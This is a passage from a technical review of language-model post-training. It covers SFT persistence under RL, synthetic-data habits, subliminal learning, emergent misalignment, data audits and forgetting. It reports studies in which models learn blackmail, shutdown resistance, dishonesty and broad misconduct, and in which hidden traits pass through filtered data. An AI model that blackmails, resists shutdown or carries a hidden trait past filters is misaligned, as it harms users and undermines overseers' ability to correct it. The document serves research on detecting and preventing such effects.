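Later training can erase what a small set of examples has taught. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that the advantage of value training through documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. RL usually lasts much longer than that, and it can reward the behaviour the developer tried to remove.

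Some evidence suggests that SFT behaviour persists. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind applied Gemini's SFT mixture to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared them with the finished models. The results were "remarkably similar" on ethical dilemmas, refusals, unsafe replies and cheating at a programming task. Most of these properties therefore seem to come from pretraining and SFT in Gemini, though the team doesn't extend the claim to other model families. The comparison also shows only that overall rates were similar, which could be true even if a rare behaviour changed.

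Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence more directly. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and ran the same RL on each. The versions that behaved better before RL still behaved better after it. But the RL tasks rewarded harmlessness, which should reinforce the correction. No version was trained on the improved chat examples without the documents, so the experiment can't show how long the effect of single-turn data alone would last. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their 2,400-example correction survives extensive RL on other tasks.

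The results are worse when the RL has other aims. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI midtrained one version of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and another on as many about AIs behaving badly. After SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two models scored about the same on most chat tests and, on average, on agentic ones. In the trading-ship task, Baines and colleagues found that midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when SFT came next, but by only 8 when RL without written reasoning came next. Both experiments tested midtraining on documents, so they are indirect evidence about chat examples.

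Reflection's work on Beam offers a way to predict what will happen. Let $\pi$ be the share of replies that show a behaviour and $L$ its log-odds, $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$. During RL, the log-odds change at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $g$ is the reward advantage, in standard deviations, of replies that show the behaviour over other replies to the same prompt, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that sets the speed of learning. RL makes the behaviour more common if $g$ is positive and less common if $g$ is negative. If $g$ is near zero, the behaviour stays as common as it was after SFT.

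The equation also explains why Reflection seeds behaviours with SFT. $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.0196 when 2% of replies show a behaviour and 0.16 when 20% do, so the log-odds initially grow about eight times as fast at 20% for the same reward advantage. For the same reason, a fault that SFT has cut to 2% will return slowly at first and then faster if replies with the fault still get higher rewards.

Reflection fitted the constant on one run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best of several sampled replies. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether faults would grow or shrink under different rewards, and Reflection used these predictions to suppress formulaic structure and needless formatting. All the runs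 came from one company, and the method needs the behaviour to appear in a sample of a few dozen prompts, with several replies to each. It can't measure misconduct that occurs only in rare situations absent from the RL tasks.

Before RL starts, a developer can sample several replies to each of a few dozen prompts that bring out the fault, and score them with the planned reward. If the faulty replies score higher than the others, the reward needs changing, because more SFT examples would only delay the fault's return. If they score lower, the correction will probably last on similar prompts. The only way to check whether it lasts in other situations is to repeat the out-of-distribution tests on checkpoints saved during RL.

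## Finding unwanted habits in model-written data

Targeted examples can teach a model a bad habit even when each one looks reasonable. In its trait study, Google DeepMind trained Gemini to ask for clarification when a question left out something important. Afterward, the model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?".

### How reasonable examples teach a bad rule

If every example in a training set pairs an unclear question with a request for clarification, a model can fit the set by asking only when a question is unclear or by always asking. Suppose a model asks for clarification with a probability of 0.99 whatever the question. Its loss on the choice between asking and answering is 0.01, as low as that of a model that asks only when it needs to. If a fifth of the examples instead pair a clear question with a direct answer, the loss on those examples is 4.6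 and the average rises to 0.93. A model that distinguishes clear questions from unclear ones can still get a loss of 0.01.

The clear questions can come from matched pairs or from ordinary SFT data mixed with the targeted set. Google DeepMind suspects that without enough clear questions, a model trained on examples of the form "if X, then Y" learns to do Y in every situation.

Reflection had a similar problem with Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes tasks in which a simulated user, such as a customer, left out information that the model had to ask for. After training on these tasks, the model also asked needless questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection made these questions less common during RL by adding two graders to the helpfulness reward. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding content, for example by asking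 for clarification instead of answering. Reflection weighted each penalty according to how often human labels agreed with the grader.

Google DeepMind instead built a tool to find such patterns in the data before training. Finding them early takes less work than correcting the model later, but a penalty during RL can work even if nobody knows which examples caused the habit.

Separate datasets can also teach a model to use a good behaviour in the wrong context. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, point out that developers assemble training data from chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a chunk often share irrelevant features. If the coding prompts happen to use formal vocabulary, the model may treat formal vocabulary as a request for code. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then gave 13 as the correct total. The model could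 do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

Murray and colleagues searched for such failures by generating prompts from combinations of features, scoring the replies, and reusing the features that produced the worst ones. Among the 75 prompts the search kept for each model, Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user on 52%, GPT-5.1 on 23% and Tulu 3 on 85%. These rates are much higher than in normal use because the prompts were selected for causing failures. When the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled many replies, most types of failure still occurred tens of percent of the time. They traced many of Tulu 3's failures to patterns in its public SFT data, and the failures persisted after RL.

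### Scanning a dataset for repeated patterns

A person reading one conversation at a time can easily miss a pattern that is ordinary in itself but far too common. Google DeepMind's tool looks for such patterns in three steps:

1. **Scan.** Software joins conversations into batches and asks a language model to list recurring features of structure, rhetoric or behaviour in each batch.
2. **Cluster.** The software merges similar features and drops any that appeared in only one scan.
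3. **Autorate.** An LLM judge looks for each remaining feature in a larger sample and counts the matches, using both a broad and a strict definition.

The last step is necessary because a language model can notice a pattern but misjudge its frequency. If a pattern's true frequency is 20%, an estimate from a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points, so the judge's mistakes are likely to matter more than sampling error. A frequent pattern isn't necessarily a problem. For example, starting with a direct verdict suits a question about whether a claim is true. It helps to compare the pattern's frequency with its frequency in good replies to similar prompts from another source.

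Google DeepMind used the tool when a model did badly on the test in which a simulated therapy client presses it to endorse delusions. Many of the training replies opened by validating the user's feelings, which seemed a likely cause. The team then retrained the model without those replies, and separately without replies that opened by agreeing with or rejecting the user's premise. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20% of the data.

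| Opening removed from the data | Rate in the model's replies, full set | Rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict on the user's premise | 52% | 41% |
| Validation of the user's feelings | 26% | 20% |

Filtering reduced each habit by only about a fifth. The rest may come from examples that the judge missed or from the ordinary SFT data in the mixture. The models scored about the same on the delusion test with and without filtering, and all scored much better than a model trained without the synthetic data. The suspected cause was therefore probably not the real one. The result also shows that a behavioural test can miss a change in style, so developers need to measure both behaviour and style.

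Filtering works better when the habit is a fixed phrase. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher model was given the correct diagnosis before writing its reasoning, and it sometimes wrote that the "ground truth" was a certain disease. A student model trained on this reasoning copied the phrase, although it was never given the answer. After the researchers removed nearly all such phrases from the data, a new student produced them in only 3 of 2,000 replies.

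### Replacing replies works better than deleting them

Behavioural traits are harder to filter out. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal June 2026 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigates why deleting bad SFT examples is often a poor way to improve Gemini's safety behaviour. The approach seemed natural because Google DeepMind had found that this behaviour comes mostly from pretraining and SFT.

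The team studied three traits of Gemini models. To measure negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and a judge rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, the team asked for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model doubted that the year was 2026. The team tested for the third trait, blackmail, with a version of the email scenario that Anthropic used.

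The team paired the same 10,000 random prompts from the *Olmo 3* SFT data with four sets of replies. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another. The team then trained the pretrained-only version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini's replies, but not when it trained on the original Olmo replies. Across all the newly generated sets, teachers that scored higher on a trait tended to produce students that did too, though students showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail. Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual SFT prompts to the Olmo ones, and the choice of teacher made little further difference.

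Next, the team tried to find the replies responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a Gemini or Olmo reply that mentioned a date, and 540 had one that involved role-play. The team either switched the teacher for one of these subsets or dropped the subset. The results for date confusion with the date subset followed the same pattern as those for blackmail with the role-play subset.

| Replies to the subset | Replies to all other prompts | Trait |
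|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Subset dropped | Olmo | Absent |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Subset dropped | Gemini | Present |

As the last two rows show, filtering out the 734 date examples left the student confused about dates, because the other 9,266 Gemini replies were enough to transmit the trait. Replacing the replies to those 734 prompts removed the confusion, because the student then had examples of a different way to treat dates. A developer who finds a bad habit should therefore have a teacher without the habit answer the same prompts, instead of only deleting the bad replies.

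The date result is more convincing than the blackmail result. No other subset affected date confusion more than its size would suggest, but almost every change affected blackmail. Blackmail increased even when Gemini's replies were used for just the 89 prompts that one of the models had refused. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, but the role-play subset may not affect blackmail more than other subsets do. Students could also blackmail less because they fail to notice the opportunity. This explains only part of the difference, because the student trained on Olmo's replies was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

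The team considered seven explanations for why filtering fails:

| Explanation | Effect of the results |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild versions of the trait | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning, in which replies carry the trait invisibly between models with the same starting weights | Weakened, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights |
| SFT makes the model identify as Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini character learned in pretraining | Simple versions weakened, because the three traits behaved differently |
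| The model infers a character from the SFT replies as a whole, and that character has the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail, possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whatever the replies | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Weakened for date confusion and blackmail |

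When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo replies at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. This is mild evidence that the model infers a character from the data as a whole, but undetected mild examples of date confusion could produce the same rise.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, unlike ordinary imitation, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything else. A student trained on these numbers often came to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B among the models in which Cloud, Le and colleagues found the effect.

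The effect is easiest to explain when the teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose further training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

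$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student can't move away from the teacher along $\delta$, whatever the prompts are about. If $\delta$ includes a preference for owls, training on numbers can pass on some of that preference. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts with different weights, because the same outputs then correspond to different changes in its parameters. The owl teacher got its preference from a prompt rather than from training, so the argument applies to it only loosely.

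Experiments mostly support the condition that teacher and student must share a starting model, but as a matter of degree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by an OLMo model that preferred cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skills can also transfer. Its teacher was very good at counting letters, and training on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base by 16.8 percentage points. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

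In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small models that shared some of their training history. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
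| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting point, but it is usually far weaker. Some of the signal was also less hidden than it seemed, because it lay in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

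How strongly a habit transfers also depends on the training method. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to each weight matrix instead of all the weights. The rank limits how many directions the addition can change. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. The LoRA paper concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that it also occurs in full training with far more data. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights made transfer stronger, so developers can't rely on them to prevent it.

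Self-generated data is especially prone to this effect because the teacher and student usually share a base model. Using a teacher from another family reduces the risk but does not eliminate it for ordinary text. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher's hidden preference can pass to other model families through its answers to everyday instructions, even after filters remove every answer that seems to reveal the preference. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work that attributes phantom transfer to subtle traces in the answers, which would make it closer to ordinary imitation.

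### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment starts from data that is visibly bad but narrow. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which imitation of the training data alone would not explain. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance answered a request for ways to make money quickly with "Rob a bank." Training on correct advice did not cause this.

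*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The intention implied by the training data seems to matter as well as the content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original study in which most of the broad misconduct disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course.

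One explanation is that bad examples strengthen a villainous character the model already learned in pretraining. OpenAI found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Similarly, the persona-subspace paper reports that blocking a small set of internal directions throughout training cut misconduct from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to a copy that had not had that training raised it to as much as 45.4%. The cause is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also warns that the measured rates depend heavily on the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned.

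A developer can't assume that good data will dilute a few bad sources. In the persona-subspace experiments, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made the broad misconduct worse. The damage may be easy to repair once someone notices it. OpenAI trained its insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and the misalignment score returned to 0%. That score came from a set of open-ended questions, so other effects may have remained.

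### What a data audit can promise

Audits are good at finding frequent, visible patterns, but they can miss a small source that has a large effect. The 89 Gemini replies that increased blackmail were less than 1% of the data. Someone who read 200 random examples from that mixture would have about a one in six chance of seeing none of those replies.

Even a reader who sees the relevant examples may not predict what a model will learn from them. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed 21 machine-learning researchers small datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%.

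Both results are weaker than they look. About 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers. On the harder task of naming the specific behaviour that a dataset was meant to cause, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The datasets came from a search for surprising side effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge, but a real auditor doesn't have a list of eight possible answers. Ye and colleagues also cite a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, Anthropic found that this dataset had made the model more dishonest.

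Checking examples individually can't rule out a signal in the set as a whole. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39% and 84% of a biased teacher's outputs, and in the worst case left examples for only 22 of 60 prompts. The set of surviving prompts might carry information about the trait even if every remaining example is clean. This can't fully explain the transfer, because traits also passed between larger models when the filter removed little.

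A developer can catch some of these effects by training a small model on the data and testing it on unrelated tasks. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of those datasets also affected all five other models they tried, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The figure was 53% for datasets whose effect none of three LLM auditors had predicted. Some effects did not reappear when they retrained the same model. The developer should therefore repeat the trial with different random seeds and compare it with a run in which another teacher answers the same prompts.

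## Why benchmark scores fall and how to protect them

After RL, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they combined the RL updates with updates on ordinary pretraining text, which recovered much of the lost performance without making people like the replies less.

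SFT can cause similar losses, for several reasons. These often occur together, but each has typical signs:

| Cause | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| Training overwrites earlier skills | Scores fall on many unrelated tests, usually further with a higher learning rate |
| The replies are unlike the model's own | Scores fall even though the replies are correct and well written |
| The replies contain facts the model doesn't know | The model gives more confident wrong answers |
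| The format or length of answers changes | Written answers get worse while multiple-choice scores hold up |
| The data leaves out a skill | One ability declines, such as calling tools |

### How far training moves the model

A model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so training that improves its chemistry answers also changes its replies on other subjects. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over the prompts of the new task:

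$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible replies to a prompt $x$. Suppose the starting model answers the question about Australia with "Canberra" 90% of the time and with "The capital is Canberra" 10% of the time. Training on full sentences might reverse those shares, which gives a divergence of 1.76. A shift to 80% and 20% gives only 0.04. Both replies are correct, but the first change takes the model much further from where it started.

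Shenfeld and colleagues ran their most detailed test on a small image network trained on both handwritten digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, then measured how well it still recognised clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

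RL caused less forgetting than SFT at the same level of performance on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to RL training on the model's own replies, which leads to a solution close to the original model. To test this, they made a set of correct digit labels that required the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so forgetting depends on how far the training examples move the model, whether the method is SFT or RL.

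KL divergence is a convenient warning sign of forgetting because a developer can measure it on the new task's prompts, without testing every old skill. However, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in its experiments, so measuring KL divergence can't replace those tests.

### Training on the model's own replies

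Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models separately on IFEval, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the number puzzle Countdown. For SFT, they used replies from the larger Llama-3.3-70B and kept only the correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO, which compares several of the model's own replies to the same prompt. The table gives the gain on the target task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

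| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues tested what protected the RL models by removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. A simpler RL method learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little. The most likely explanation was therefore that the RL models trained on their own replies, known as on-policy data.

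Self-generated data doesn't automatically give SFT the same protection. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on correct replies from its own starting checkpoint, its scores on other tasks still fell a lot. When they had the current model write new replies before each pass through the data, those scores fell little or not at all, and accuracy on the target task was at least as high as when they trained on the 70-billion-parameter teacher's replies. They tested this on two Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as the targets.

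Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, also found that self-generated replies need to be current; replies from just one training stage earlier were already too old. They converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that reads and writes text one byte at a time, and in pilot runs compared six ways of training a model to reason more briefly. Accuracy stayed at 49% after about three passes over the model's own current, correct replies. All four recipes that used other writers' data lost 5 to 14 points, regardless of content quality.

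These comparisons are good evidence for using a model's own replies to change its style. They are weaker evidence about teaching it something new, because the aim was to shorten reasoning that the model could already do. A model's own correct replies also can't teach it a fact or method that it never produces.

Another pilot comparison supports the loss mask. When Zhang and colleagues computed the loss on earlier parts of conversations that others had written, the model's prediction error rose by 26% on code and 16% on English. These increases disappeared when they computed the loss only on the current reply. In the main run, the original Qwen model therefore rewrote each assistant turn separately without changing the earlier conversation, and the loss covered only the new turn.

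Without its reasoning mode, the byte model matched the original within the margin of error on four of seven tests and scored 4 to 6 points lower on two others. These results don't show how much self-generated dialogue helped, because more than half of the text that counted toward the loss was encyclopedia text written by people, and Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the main run with another model's dialogue. Generating the data also took more compute than the main training, about 2,190 GPU-hours including outside services compared with about 1,430.

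### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

The SFT losses in the Llama and Qwen table may be partly avoidable with different training settings. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general capabilities while keeping comparable performance on the target domain. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, then reran several cases in which SFT had appeared to cause severe forgetting.

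On a tool-use task for Qwen2.5-7B, the settings with the highest tool-use score caused severe forgetting. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more on a set of general tests. Joshi and colleagues also reran the experiment behind the worst SFT result in *Retaining by Doing*, in which Llama lost 38.5 points after training on MMLU. With gentler settings, SFT matched RL's gain on MMLU with essentially no forgetting.

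Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same target score even after ten passes through the data. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. For the same number of passes, a batch of 16 gives twice as many updates as a batch of 32, so the model can learn the task in many small steps. The two experiments also used different data, since Chen and colleagues tested the learning rate on replies from the starting model.

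Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is also given the example answer. They chose the settings for both methods based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in the average score on the general tests.

| New task for Qwen2.5-7B | SFT gain | SFT drop | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation drop |
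|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Choosing the SFT settings by the chemistry score alone would have added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 points to the drop. A developer who tunes only for the new skill can therefore cause most of the forgetting without noticing. On-policy training still had a clear advantage on the bar exam. With the loss on the general tests limited to 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the exam, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. On-policy data thus seems most useful when a task requires a large change to the model, while careful settings are enough for easier changes.

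Making fewer passes over the data is a less reliable remedy. In the runs by Joshi and colleagues, severe forgetting began early, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. At a low learning rate, a third pass raised the new-task score slightly, but the score stayed below what a higher rate achieved in two. The main drawback of a low rate is slower training. In experiments on small models, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that once the rate was low, halving it doubled the steps needed to reach the same result without further reducing forgetting.

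No single learning rate is safe for every model. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the rate depends on both the model and the new task, and that some updates damage old skills without improving the new one. A lower rate can even make a short run worse. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base began with an IFEval score of 64.2%. After one pass over reasoning data, it scored 54.3% at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and 40.5% at $1 \times 10^{-5}$. A second pass at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6%. The lower rate also produced smaller gains on competition mathematics. One possible explanation is that the model had started to imitate long reasoning but had not yet learned to finish it with a usable answer.

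Developers therefore have to search for suitable settings, and Joshi and colleagues found two ways to shorten the search. They chose the same settings using only three tests (MMLU, the MATH benchmark and refusals of harmful prompts) as they did using all nine categories in their general set. They also tried starting with the smallest batch size and repeatedly halving the range of learning rates. If scores on the general tests dropped by more than 2 points, they tried a lower rate next; otherwise, they tried a higher one. This took 4 runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam the combined score was 2.7 points below the best.

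They found no warning sign of severe forgetting in the training run. Neither the change in the weights nor the loss on the new task distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others. They did not track KL divergence, which is an obvious measure to try next given the results in *RL's Razor*.

### Replaying earlier data

A low learning rate limits change in general, but it doesn't tell the model which behaviour to keep. Replay does, by mixing data from an earlier training stage into the current one. Marek and colleagues express it as an extra term in the loss:

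$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The replay term can be the ordinary next-token loss on old text, or the KL divergence between a frozen copy of the starting model and the model in training, which penalises any change in the predictions for that text. The KL divergence takes more compute because the frozen copy has to process the replay text too.

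Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With strong replay, it learned the new material with very little forgetting. Replay worked about as well with text generated by the model itself, which matters because most developers of open models don't publish their pretraining data.

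In one experiment, an existing assistant, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, was trained on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that begins a document, this model writes text much like its pretraining data, such as the start of a research paper or a Python program. Applying the KL penalty to this text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on the public pretraining data for Olmo 3, used as a substitute for Llama's. Ordinary next-token training on the Olmo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar kind of text. A developer without the original pretraining data should therefore use the KL penalty, or at least replay text from the model itself.

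This success is consistent with the finding that replies from the starting checkpoint don't protect a model, because the two kinds of self-generated data serve different purposes. Chen and colleagues' model generated answers to the new task, so nothing in the data exercised its other skills. Marek and colleagues' model generated general text, and the replay term kept its predictions on that text stable.

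Replay barely reduces performance on the new task as long as the model has enough capacity for both the old and new tasks. Marek and colleagues pretrained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the compute-optimal 20 or so. It could not learn Spanish without forgetting some English, whereas a model of the same kind trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could. With strong replay, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss on Spanish. Many small assistants have had very long pretraining, so they may face the same limit. When a model has enough capacity, replay can also save training time, because it allows a high learning rate without the usual forgetting.

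Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, describes using replay in a Turkish assistant with 151 million parameters. Pretraining text made up 15% of the SFT mixture, but the model's score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, still fell from 35.3% to 33.2%, and its score on Turkish grammar fell from 92.4% to 90.1%. Teke did not compare the model with a version trained without replay, so these results don't show how much replay helped.

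Pretraining text can preserve knowledge and general language ability, but it contains few examples of an assistant following instructions or calling tools. For those skills, the natural data to replay is the SFT data the model learned them from. In its trait study, Google DeepMind found that fine-tuning a finished Gemini checkpoint on synthetic trait examples alone was much more likely to cause a behavioural collapse, in which the model applied a narrow habit almost everywhere. Every prompt in the synthetic data was an opportunity to show a trait, so many ordinary kinds of request never appeared. These included tool calls, and their absence had weakened Gemini's tool use.

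Mixing the synthetic examples with the SFT data used to train the original checkpoint helped a lot. The team generally trained on this mixture from a pretrained or midtrained checkpoint, so the different starting point may explain part of the improvement. The team gives no figures for the effect of mixing alone. It checked the final models' general ability with side-by-side chat comparisons and a test of agentic coding, which showed little change.

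In pilot runs, Zhang and colleagues also found that training on a narrow dataset first and adding normal data afterwards restored the model's general behaviour but not its lost abilities. They therefore mixed general dialogue into the training from the first step. Mixing reduces the targeted examples' share of the data, so a developer may need to test several proportions to keep the new behaviour strong enough.

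### Skills missing from the data

Ordinary SFT data can also have gaps. Most chats are short, for example, so they give a model little practice at reading long documents. Beam acquired its context window of a million tokens during midtraining, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and Reflection added during SFT the long-document questions described earlier. The training loss covers only the answers, so the main drawback of these examples is the extra computation. A developer who leaves them out should at least test the model on long documents separately, because a benchmark of short questions can't detect a decline in that ability.

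Teke's results suggest that adding data works well when a whole class of examples is missing. At one stage, the Turkish model refused only 34 of 64 differently worded requests about dangerous substances. Once the SFT data included many more phrasings, it refused all 64. But no change to the data helped the model keep track of who was who in a long story, which Teke attributes to the model's small size. If several rounds of good examples don't raise a score, switching to a larger model may work better than adding more data.

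### New facts and guessing

If a training example answers a question about an obscure person the model has never encountered, the model can lower its loss only by producing details it has no basis for. It may learn the fact, but it may also learn to produce plausible details whenever someone asks about an unfamiliar subject. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, using 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each.

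Ordinary SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the authors from 53.5% to 83.5%. However, the model's score fell by 13.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by 9.8 points on a test of recognising hallucinations. Its MMLU score also fell by 19.6 points, so general forgetting probably contributed to the other two losses, along with any new tendency to guess.

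Their method, FINCH, changes the learning rate according to the loss. Under standard mathematical assumptions, the forgetting at each training step has an upper limit whose main term is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the loss on the batch. Unfamiliar facts have a high loss at first, so a constant learning rate risks the most damage early in training. FINCH keeps the limit roughly constant by setting

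$$\eta = \min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}}},\ \eta_{\max}\right)$$

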